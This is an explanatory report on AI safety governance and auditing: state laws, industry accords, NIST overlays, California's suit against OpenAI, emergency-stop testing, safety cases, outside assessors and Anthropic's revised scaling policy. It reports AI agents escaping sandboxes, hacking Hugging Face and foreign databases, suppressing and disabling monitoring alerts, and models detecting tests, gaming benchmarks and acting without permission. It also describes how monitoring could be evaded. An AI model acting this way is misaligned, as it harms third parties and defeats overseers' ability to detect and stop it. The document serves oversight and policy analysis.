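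A loosely worded framework can still lead to precise controls. When Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard in May 2025, the measures included requiring two people to approve access to the model weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Both are close to measures in the SL5 draft. Anthropic chose them to reach a stated level of protection, and could replace them with others it thought worked as well.

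Which promises are enforceable also depends on which document the law refers to. A developer that has one document for its legal duties and another for its own policy, as OpenAI does, could put its ambitious promises only in the second. SB 53 partly addresses this by banning misleading statements about a company's management of catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI sets both the thresholds and the safeguards, so it can change either without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes what the law requires.

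### The White House Accord and a joint standards body

The leaders or senior executives of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. CBS News quotes a description of it as a "statement of principles" under which the companies will voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that it is nonbinding. The word "robust" leaves companies even more discretion than the EU's "adequate", because no regulator can fine them for failing to meet it.

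The Accord has had at least one practical result. ITPro reports that OpenAI connects its agreements with four outside assessors to a commitment in the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. The assessors can see model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, which gives them far more information than a published framework does. The arrangement still depends on OpenAI's consent, since the company can decide whether to renew the agreements.

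A voluntary promise can also have some legal force, because a state can accuse a company of deceiving customers if the company tells them it has robust internal controls and has none. The Accord may therefore be easier to enforce as a public statement than as an agreement.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body of their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, had publicly proposed an industry-wide body in July.

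Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may launch a joint AI safety body in late 2026 or early 2027, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) repeats that report's provisional name for the body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and describes its main task as setting practical benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments. The companies were also considering whether it should assess models itself.

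Such benchmarks could give the two developers' promises a common meaning. If the body decided that "access only for staff who need it" means approval by two people, both developers would have to require that approval. The reports describe no power to punish a member that fell short.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the authority would be modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is private, but most firms that sell securities to the public must join it by law. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. Hassabis proposed a body with government backing in July, but the plan The Information reported has no government oversight, so the authority would lack the legal force that makes FINRA hard for firms to ignore.

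Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat. Meta prefers each company to take responsibility for its own products. One argument for this position is that three large companies writing the rules together could make them expensive for smaller rivals to follow. But if membership is optional, the developers that most need a standard can stay out.

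### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST takes the opposite approach to the state laws. Its overlays will name controls from SP 800-53 and explain how to apply them to AI, so that assessors everywhere could test systems against the same text. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* says that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST renamed the overlays on 20 October but left its earlier documents unchanged, so the existing drafts still use the old name, COSAiS.

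The name suggests something more dramatic than the contents. NIST plans five overlays:

- using a generative assistant, such as a chatbot
- using and adjusting predictive AI, such as a system that scores loan applications
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The page lists two documents, an August 2025 concept paper that proposes the series and a January 2026 annotated outline that covers predictive AI. The outline is a discussion draft, which precedes the initial public draft. An organisation that wants an official overlay for an agent therefore has to wait, even though the gap in the baselines is widest for agents.

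The outline for predictive AI assumes that the organisation has already implemented NIST's moderate baseline, which is reasonable for scoring loan applications. If the agent overlays assume the same baseline, they will have to add everything that the baselines leave out, including the two-person rule and protection against insiders.

The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, which are the FIPS 199 objectives with users added. These objectives suit the theft of weights and the poisoning of training data, both of which the project covers, better than they suit harmful actions. If the grid agent, working from accurate data and within its permissions, cut off a hospital to keep the rest of the grid stable, it would not disclose or corrupt any information, and every computer would still be running. An assessor could call the lost electricity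 a loss of availability only by extending the term from information to power.

NIST may cover some of this, because the overlays will draw on three of its other documents, including draft guidance on preventing people from misusing powerful models to harm public safety. How much it will cover won't be clear until it publishes the volumes on agents.

Even a finished overlay would affect developers only indirectly. Federal agencies could apply it to their own systems and write it into contracts with suppliers. A developer that sells nothing to the government could ignore it, unless a state law or a court treated it as evidence of good practice. SB 53 could give the overlay a little influence, since developers must explain in their frameworks how they take national standards into account.

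### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the intrusion into Hugging Face and other incidents. The suit is the first real indication of how a state will treat a failure of these controls in court. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than modern AI.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". These allegations compare OpenAI's conduct with its own statements and policies, so the state would have had less basis for a complaint against a company that had made no public assurances and had no policies. The example of the two developers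 shows the same weakness.

A public nuisance claim does not depend on a developer's promises. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the claim weighs the harm that unsafe testing could do to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the testing's social value. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Through a nuisance claim, a plaintiff can therefore ask a court to consider harm to others that a firm's own accounts leave out.

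Neither of these older, general laws has a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the state can use them to act on an intrusion that injured nobody. They are more useful in such a case than SB 53, which was written for frontier AI but whose definition of catastrophic risk would exclude the intrusion.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July support this claim, since they gave staff evidence that something was wrong before the attack. The complaint also cites unauthorised access to foreign government databases, and OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself, and that they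 are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of "lost control", which could cover both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a server.

According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, internal use, the weakest of OpenAI's three stages, had a flaw in one of the protections it depends on most.

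OpenAI told NPR that the suit seems to target it alone for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. Anthropic and AISI have also had incidents, but following common industry practice is not always a good defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court decided that the whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them. That case was about negligence and this suit is about nuisance, so the precedent doesn't settle it, but a judge could reason similarly about monitoring.

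The two sides also disagree about facts. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own staff noticed suspicious activity and linked it to Hugging Face. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and answering subpoenas mostly with public material, while OpenAI says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), thinks the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account. A settlement might prevent that. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

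The fines might be small. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would together pay

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

SB 53 allows more than that for a single violation. The total would be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every person who relied on one, as California courts have sometimes done. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

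The order that California seeks could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* predicts that a win for the state would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge would have to decide what counts as secure. An order to use "adequate monitoring" would be as vague as the frameworks, while an order to suspend any test within 60 seconds of an unexplained internet connection would be a specific control that a court could enforce. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, at least at first, and the judge would have to write it with the help of experts who disagree about what works.

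## Testing and auditing whether a control works

If a court ordered OpenAI to suspend any suspicious test within 60 seconds, somebody would have to check that the company could do it. An auditor can check three claims about a control: that the organisation has installed it (existence), that it does what its description promises when somebody uses it (operation), and that it prevents the harm (effectiveness), which it may fail to do even when it operates perfectly.

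### Existence, operation and effectiveness

The hard stop that lets the utility halt its grid agent from outside shows what evidence each claim needs.

| Claim | Meaning for the hard stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The utility has a button that makes the gateway reject the agent's commands | Design documents, the gateway's settings, interviews with the officers |
| Operation | The button removes the agent's authority within 60 seconds, whichever officer presses it | Timed drills, some of them unannounced and at night; logs of real stops |
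| Effectiveness | The stop prevents a large blackout when the agent goes wrong | Drills that begin with a hidden fault; the agent's speed and largest possible action; attempts by a capable model to get round the stop; a trial of the fallback controller |

An auditor could confirm in an afternoon that a control exists, but would need months of records to confirm that it operates. Accountants already separate the two in SOC 2 reports on service companies. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period. Accountants call the latter "operating effectiveness", a confusing name because a button that worked in 12 monthly drills may still be too slow to prevent a blackout.

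NIST also asks assessors to consider a control's outcomes, but ordinary audits mostly check that the control exists and operates. That is reasonable for a password rule. Thousands of organisations have used such rules, so security staff know roughly what they prevent, but nobody has comparable experience with stopping AI agents.

OpenAI's own figures show how far apart operation and effectiveness can be. Its Control Room stops a research job within 35 seconds of an order, which an auditor could confirm with a stopwatch. But somebody has to give the order. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then have 30 more minutes to establish that the alert is false, and should otherwise pause the activity. If both steps take the full time, the stop is complete after

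30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds = 60 minutes and 35 seconds.

The part that the auditor timed is about 1% of the total.

Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the harm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI ran its new monitoring on recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which left ample time for even a slow response. In the September incident, the monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The grid agent, by contrast, could disconnect all of the utility's customers in eight seconds.

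A replay is good evidence because it starts with a real failure, but OpenAI already knew what that failure looked like when it improved the monitoring. The replay also doesn't show what the staff would have done. Before the July breach, they received an alert and let the test continue. A stronger test would stage new kinds of incidents without telling the people on call, and count how many they stop in time.

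### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the utility runs n drills of its hard stop and none fails. If the stop's true failure rate is p and the drills are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the solution is close to

p ≈ 3/n.

| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
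|---|---|
| 12 (monthly for a year) | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A year of perfect monthly drills therefore doesn't rule out a stop that fails one time in five, though the stop may be far more reliable than that. If one drill fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the utility would need about 4.7 million drills, with no further failures, to support a failure rate of one in a million. If the utility repairs the fault, it should restart the count, because the earlier drills tested a different stop.

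At ten minutes each, three million drills would take 57 years on one test rig. The utility could finish them in three weeks on 1,000 simulated grids, but a simulation leaves out the officers, the telephone network and the switches in the field, which may well be the parts that fail.

Using several layers of protection reduces the number of drills needed. If the utility tests each of two safeguards 3,000 times without a failure, it can argue that each fails less than once in 1,000 times, and that both fail together less than once in a million. (Its confidence that both one-in-1,000 bounds hold could be as low as about 90%.) That takes 6,000 drills instead of three million. But the argument works only if the safeguards fail independently, which separate drills can't show. An engineer has to show it from the design, for example by tracing where each safeguard gets its power.

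The 3/n bound also requires the drills to resemble the situations in which people will need the stop. If every drill takes place on a calm afternoon, even thousands of successes don't show how reliable the stop would be in a January storm. The utility may learn little more from running an identical test a million times on the same software than from running it once. When the developer supplies a new version of the model, the old results may no longer apply.

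### When the test differs from real use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. The company attributes the failures to persistent models having more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A one-hour test may therefore miss failures that would appear in a week-long job.

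Unlike a relay, an AI agent may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests in ten, and always respects its limits when it does. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% the developer would calculate from all 3,000. If the agent recognises every test, the trials provide no bound at all.

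In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests by asking them to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Models have become far more capable since then, so they are probably better at this now. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI now advises developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress.

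Models also mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic's models thought they were in a simulation when they broke into real organisations. A tester therefore needs evidence about what a model believed before assuming that a model which behaves well in an obvious test would behave worse in use, or the reverse. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, but a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

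The utility can test the hard stop by telling a capable model to try to defeat it. The result then depends less on whether the agent would have behaved well anyway. The model might still hold back on purpose, so a successful attack is much stronger evidence that the stop can be defeated than a failed attack is that the stop works.

OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations similarly recommends that a report specify which claim the test was meant to check and what evidence shows that the result is valid. It also separates tests of what a model can do from tests of how well a safeguard holds, which are easy to confuse. If a model fails to break out of a sandbox, the sandbox may be strong or the model may be bad at breaking out, and only a strong sandbox would reassure a developer about its next model.

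### Safety cases

No practical number of drills can prove a failure rate of one in a million, so part of the proof has to come from reasoning about the system. A safety case sets out that reasoning as a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to development as well as deployment, so a developer should be able to explain why it is safe enough to train a model at all.

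A short safety case for the grid agent might look like this:

- **Claim:** The current version of the agent will not cut off 100,000 people while it runs this utility's grid.
- **Argument:** Relays limit disconnections to 20,000 customers at a time. If the relays fail, the gateway slows the agent's commands enough for an officer to stop it.
- **Evidence:** Relay tests, the gateway's settings, timed drills with hidden faults, and a record of a strong model's attacks on the gateway.
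- **Rebuttals:** The relays and the gateway may share a power supply. The agent may find the maintenance account. The drills may have missed bad weather.

The utility has to answer each rebuttal with evidence or change its claim. For example, if it can't give the relays a separate power supply, it might let the agent control service to only 80,000 customers.

An auditor with a checklist could approve the relays, the gateway and the button one by one without asking about their power supply. But checklists are cheaper, they let a customer compare two suppliers, and a supplier can't excuse a missing item with an argument. A safety case depends much more on its reader's skill, and it may still need to include a checklist for the routine controls.

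In its statement of 28 September 2026, which made full safety cases the ideal for frontier training, OpenAI explained that rigour on the level of aviation is hard to achieve because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. The Indian Express lists several of the guidelines in the statement:

- Stop rewarding models for cheating during training.
- Hide a model's reasoning from the automatic graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring of its reasoning.
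- Attack the sandboxes and research infrastructure with saved versions of the model in training.
- Store agents' records where nobody can alter them.
- Alert an on-call person to misbehaviour, and pause the run automatically.

Most of these guidelines describe controls or sources of evidence. A developer could follow all of them and still lack an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

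By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but neither is an outside body. OpenAI's internal checks have still had some effect. The company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was less honest with users about its own actions and sometimes went ahead without permission. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that the September guidelines, fully implemented, would be far ahead of current practice but might still be inadequate.

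Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. She writes that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to game the benchmark. This is a serious objection to a safety case that rests on such scores. It applies less to the grid agent's relays, which an engineer can test without knowing anything about the model's aims.

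Older industries have also had bad safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, had undermined work on the safety case. Many of the hazards in the document were still unresolved. A developer that has already announced a release date could likewise assume that its system is safe. It would help to pay somebody outside the project to look for rebuttals to the safety case, and to publish the ones the developer couldn't answer.

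### The Cloud Security Alliance's audit plan

The Cloud Security Alliance is instead starting from controls and trained assessors. Its April plan calls for test protocols for the Catastrophic Risk Annex, due by the end of 2026, that cover resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its restrictions), enforcement of limits on tools, and the reliability of containment and rollback. The evidence would include logs, the results of staged attacks, and incident drills. The Alliance also plans to train assessors alongside the pilot audits in 2027.

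Testing whether an agent can bypass human approval, as the Alliance proposes, is more ambitious than reviewing documents, and could provide evidence that the control is effective as well as in operation. But assessors can only test a control that is defined precisely. If the final annex requires people to be able to stop a system "promptly" without defining the term, an assessor can't fail a stop that takes ten minutes.

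The annex would extend an existing programme, STAR for AI, whose levels range from self-assessment to a Level 2 designation. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* reports that Level 2 requires a questionnaire and outside certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and reviews for managing AI. A certificate is good evidence that the utility reviews its grid agent every year, but the pilot audits will also have to test the systems themselves to establish whether the stop button prevents blackouts.

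### The draft annex's alignment table

Organisations that follow several standards often rely on mappings, which are tables that match the controls in one document to requirements in another. The unofficial draft annex of March 2026 has such a table, but some of its rows wrongly list "Detect", "Respond" and "Recover" under NIST AI 600-1, NIST's guidance on generative AI. Those three functions come from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The functions in AI 600-1 are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

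An auditor who looked up one of these rows would find no such function in AI 600-1. The draft also gives the harm threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as more than 1,000 deaths or $100 billion, which is too low.

The wrong function names would be easy to correct. For a hard stop, the right entry is probably Manage 2.4 in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which calls for ways to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. But Manage 2.4 sets no deadline, so a utility whose stop takes an hour could satisfy it and still fail the draft's 60-second limit.

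Even an accurate mapping therefore shows only that two requirements deal with the same subject. It can help an auditor find existing evidence, but the auditor still has to compare the requirements and test the control. Compliance by mapping skips both steps, so an error in the table carries over into every report that uses it. Anyone checking these rows against AI 600-1 would have noticed the wrong names within minutes, which suggests that nobody checked them before the draft went online.

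### The outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. The newsletter writer thezvi describes the terms in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to freely |
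| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not announced | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not announced | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

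Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that two outside assessors, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October.

The new assessments mostly cover the models and OpenAI's tests of them. According to thezvi, none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. No outside group has announced a test of Control Room, for instance. A further METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring would come closest to an audit of a control, but METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on its scope.

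An assessor's result means little unless the assessor has enough access to choose what to examine. Suppose a training run produces a million transcripts. If an assessor reads 300 at random and finds no sabotage, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share containing sabotage that the assessor would recognise. The rule gives no bound if OpenAI picks the 300, because the sample may leave out the worst cases.

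Access to people is just as important. People decided to let the tests continue before the July breach, and an agent's transcript wouldn't show why. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage employees who want to report a problem quietly.

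Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements fall well short of that. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may do so, since these are only the first agreements. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes METR's view that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

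An assessor also needs to be independent, because even one with full access could soften its conclusions if it needs the developer's money or goodwill. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR therefore still depends on companies continuing to invite it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessment teams. In thezvi's view, Goodfire's work looks much like a contract to help OpenAI, which may be useful but isn't an audit.

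The rules on publication are better. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

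Assessors' access will matter even more if developers have to pass a test before they build stronger models. OpenAI has proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a capability limit. The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but it calculated the values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. An assessor would need to run that code before anyone could rely on the limit.

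## Whether the controls can be specified in advance

Before an assessor can test a limit, somebody has to write it down. Developers, safety researchers and standards bodies disagree about whether anyone can usefully do this for AI systems that don't exist yet. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "specify", because a rule can fix four different things. For the hard stop on the utility's grid agent, they might be:

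| What the rule fixes | Rule for the grid agent | What the writer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The agent must not cut off 100,000 people | How much harm is unacceptable |
| Function | An officer can remove the agent's authority by a route the agent can't block | Where the agent's authority comes from |
| Value | The stop takes at most 60 seconds | How fast the agent can do damage |
| Evidence | An outsider runs 100 unannounced drills and none fails | How the stop could fail |

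An engineer could have written the function before anyone built a grid agent, because the agent's commands have to pass through something people can close. But to choose the 60 seconds sensibly, the engineer would need to know that this agent sends ten commands a second.

People who seem to disagree are often discussing different rows. The SL5 draft mostly specifies what the controls must do and leaves its cap on outbound data blank, while the draft annex of March 2026 sets values such as 60 seconds. Someone could consistently reject the annex's 60-second value and accept the SL5 draft's air gap.

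### The case for writing controls early

The most practical argument for specifying controls in advance is that some take a long time to build. The SL5 Task Force wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer can rewrite an access rule in an afternoon, but shielding a data centre takes longer, and chips take longer still. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features need years of development, and that a customer who misses the design stage can't influence the design afterwards.

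A developer that builds early may build the wrong thing, though. Under the SL5 draft, the building rules that a site needs depend on whether the developer fears only theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and models acting on their own. Nobody has settled that question. But the two possible mistakes don't cost the same. Suppose that shielding adds $50 million to a new building and would cost $400 million to add later. Building it now is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above

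50 ÷ 400 = 12.5%,

even before counting the years without protection. This argument is strong for walls and chips, but it gives no reason to fix an alarm setting that staff can change in a minute.

Another argument for specifying controls in advance is that a company makes better promises before it knows which product launch they will delay. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that responsible scaling policies create urgency around protective measures and make a pause more likely if the measures aren't ready in time. However, a company can rewrite its own promise, and a promise that would delay a launch gives the company a reason not to notice that its condition has been met. Outside enforcement would avoid much of this problem, and Christiano did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation.

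The Cloud Security Alliance argues for its annex partly on the grounds that auditors can't validate a control that is too abstract. Without a common text, two assessors may examine the same stop button and reach opposite conclusions, each by a reasonable standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which asks for arguments instead of lists of controls, concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is. But a common text can also spread a mistake. If every utility adopted a 60-second stop, assessors could compare the stops easily, but all of them might be too slow. Auditors need a shared text that they can test, but it could specify how to calculate the time limit instead of setting one limit for everyone.

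Finally, the first failure may be too severe to learn from. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework accepts in a footnote that some risks may call for significant safeguards even though the harm has never happened. This is a good reason to put a control in place early, but it doesn't mean that anyone knows how to specify a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect milder warnings to come first, and the Hugging Face intrusion was one, but OpenAI could not have counted on getting it. The case for early controls is strongest for those that help against many kinds of failure, such as isolation or a way to stop the system, and weakest for those designed around one imagined scenario.

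### The case against

The main argument on the other side is that nobody knows the threat well enough. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares AI with nuclear power, where risk assessment deals with a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core. AI could potentially automate anything a human mind can do, so its list of possible accidents has no obvious end. Even for chemical and biological weapons alone, a developer would want to know:

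- which steps of making a weapon AI can help with, for which weapons and which people
- how to recognise a model that can give this help
- how to stop those people from getting the help from the model or stealing its weights

When Karnofsky wrote, there were no cases or accident statistics from which to answer these questions. He thought solid answers might have to wait for AI systems that clearly pose the risk, and by then the risk might already be significant.

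But many controls don't depend on the answers. Most of the controls missing in the Hugging Face intrusion, such as separate passwords, were old ones, even though the threat was new.

Numbers are more vulnerable to this criticism than functions. Anthropic's first policy required a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had forced staff to prioritize frequent testing. It also downgraded a threshold for autonomous abilities after deciding that the levels it had first picked did not call for its stricter safeguards. Trying a number can show that it is wrong, as it did with the three-month interval. That is an acceptable way to set a testing schedule, but a terrible way to find out how fast an emergency stop has to be.

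Jonas Schuett and colleagues argue in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that specific rules also encourage box-ticking and soon go out of date. An organisation that ticks every box may wrongly believe it is safe, and so may its customers. Anthropic likewise found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future models. But a written argument can also give false assurance, as the Nimrod safety case did.

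Policies can become outdated as models change. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces (Anthropic, 2026). By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and take actions in many steps. OpenAI's framework provides for a review at least once a year. However, the company first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated one Critical on 1 September, so the entire move from High to Critical could have happened between two annual reviews. The timing of reviews should therefore depend on what the models can do as well as on the calendar.

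Some parts of a rule become outdated much faster than others. Least privilege and two-person approval are older than today's AI models and still useful, but tests of dangerous abilities can be outdated within months. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model exploits known software flaws, and OpenAI had to build a new version from 20 more recent flaws because the model might have seen the old ones in training. A rule that required tests on recently disclosed flaws would still work, while one that named ExploitBench would already need replacing.

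### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the best-known promise of this kind. It matched levels of model ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if it could not provide the safeguards its models required. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in considerable detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about such models.

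The pledge always included an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

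Version 3 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Protection against state hackers, roughly SL4 on RAND's scale, is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic will still delay a model in two situations, both of which involve a model able to do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

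- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It then delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every developer of such a model can make that argument. It then delays until its own protection is as good as theirs.

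If even one such competitor is careless and close behind, neither commitment applies.

Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also found that government action was slow and that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is not currently possible and will probably need help from the national security community.

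The remaining reason is that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but in biology they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases anyway, but it concedes that, because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

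Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold. Declaring it would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Most critics objected to the broken promise more than to the new safeguards. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He also thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, would rather Anthropic change the policy openly than breach it quietly, but expects the company to use its competitors' behaviour as an excuse for almost any release. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company hasn't committed to anything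 if it can change the commitment at any time.

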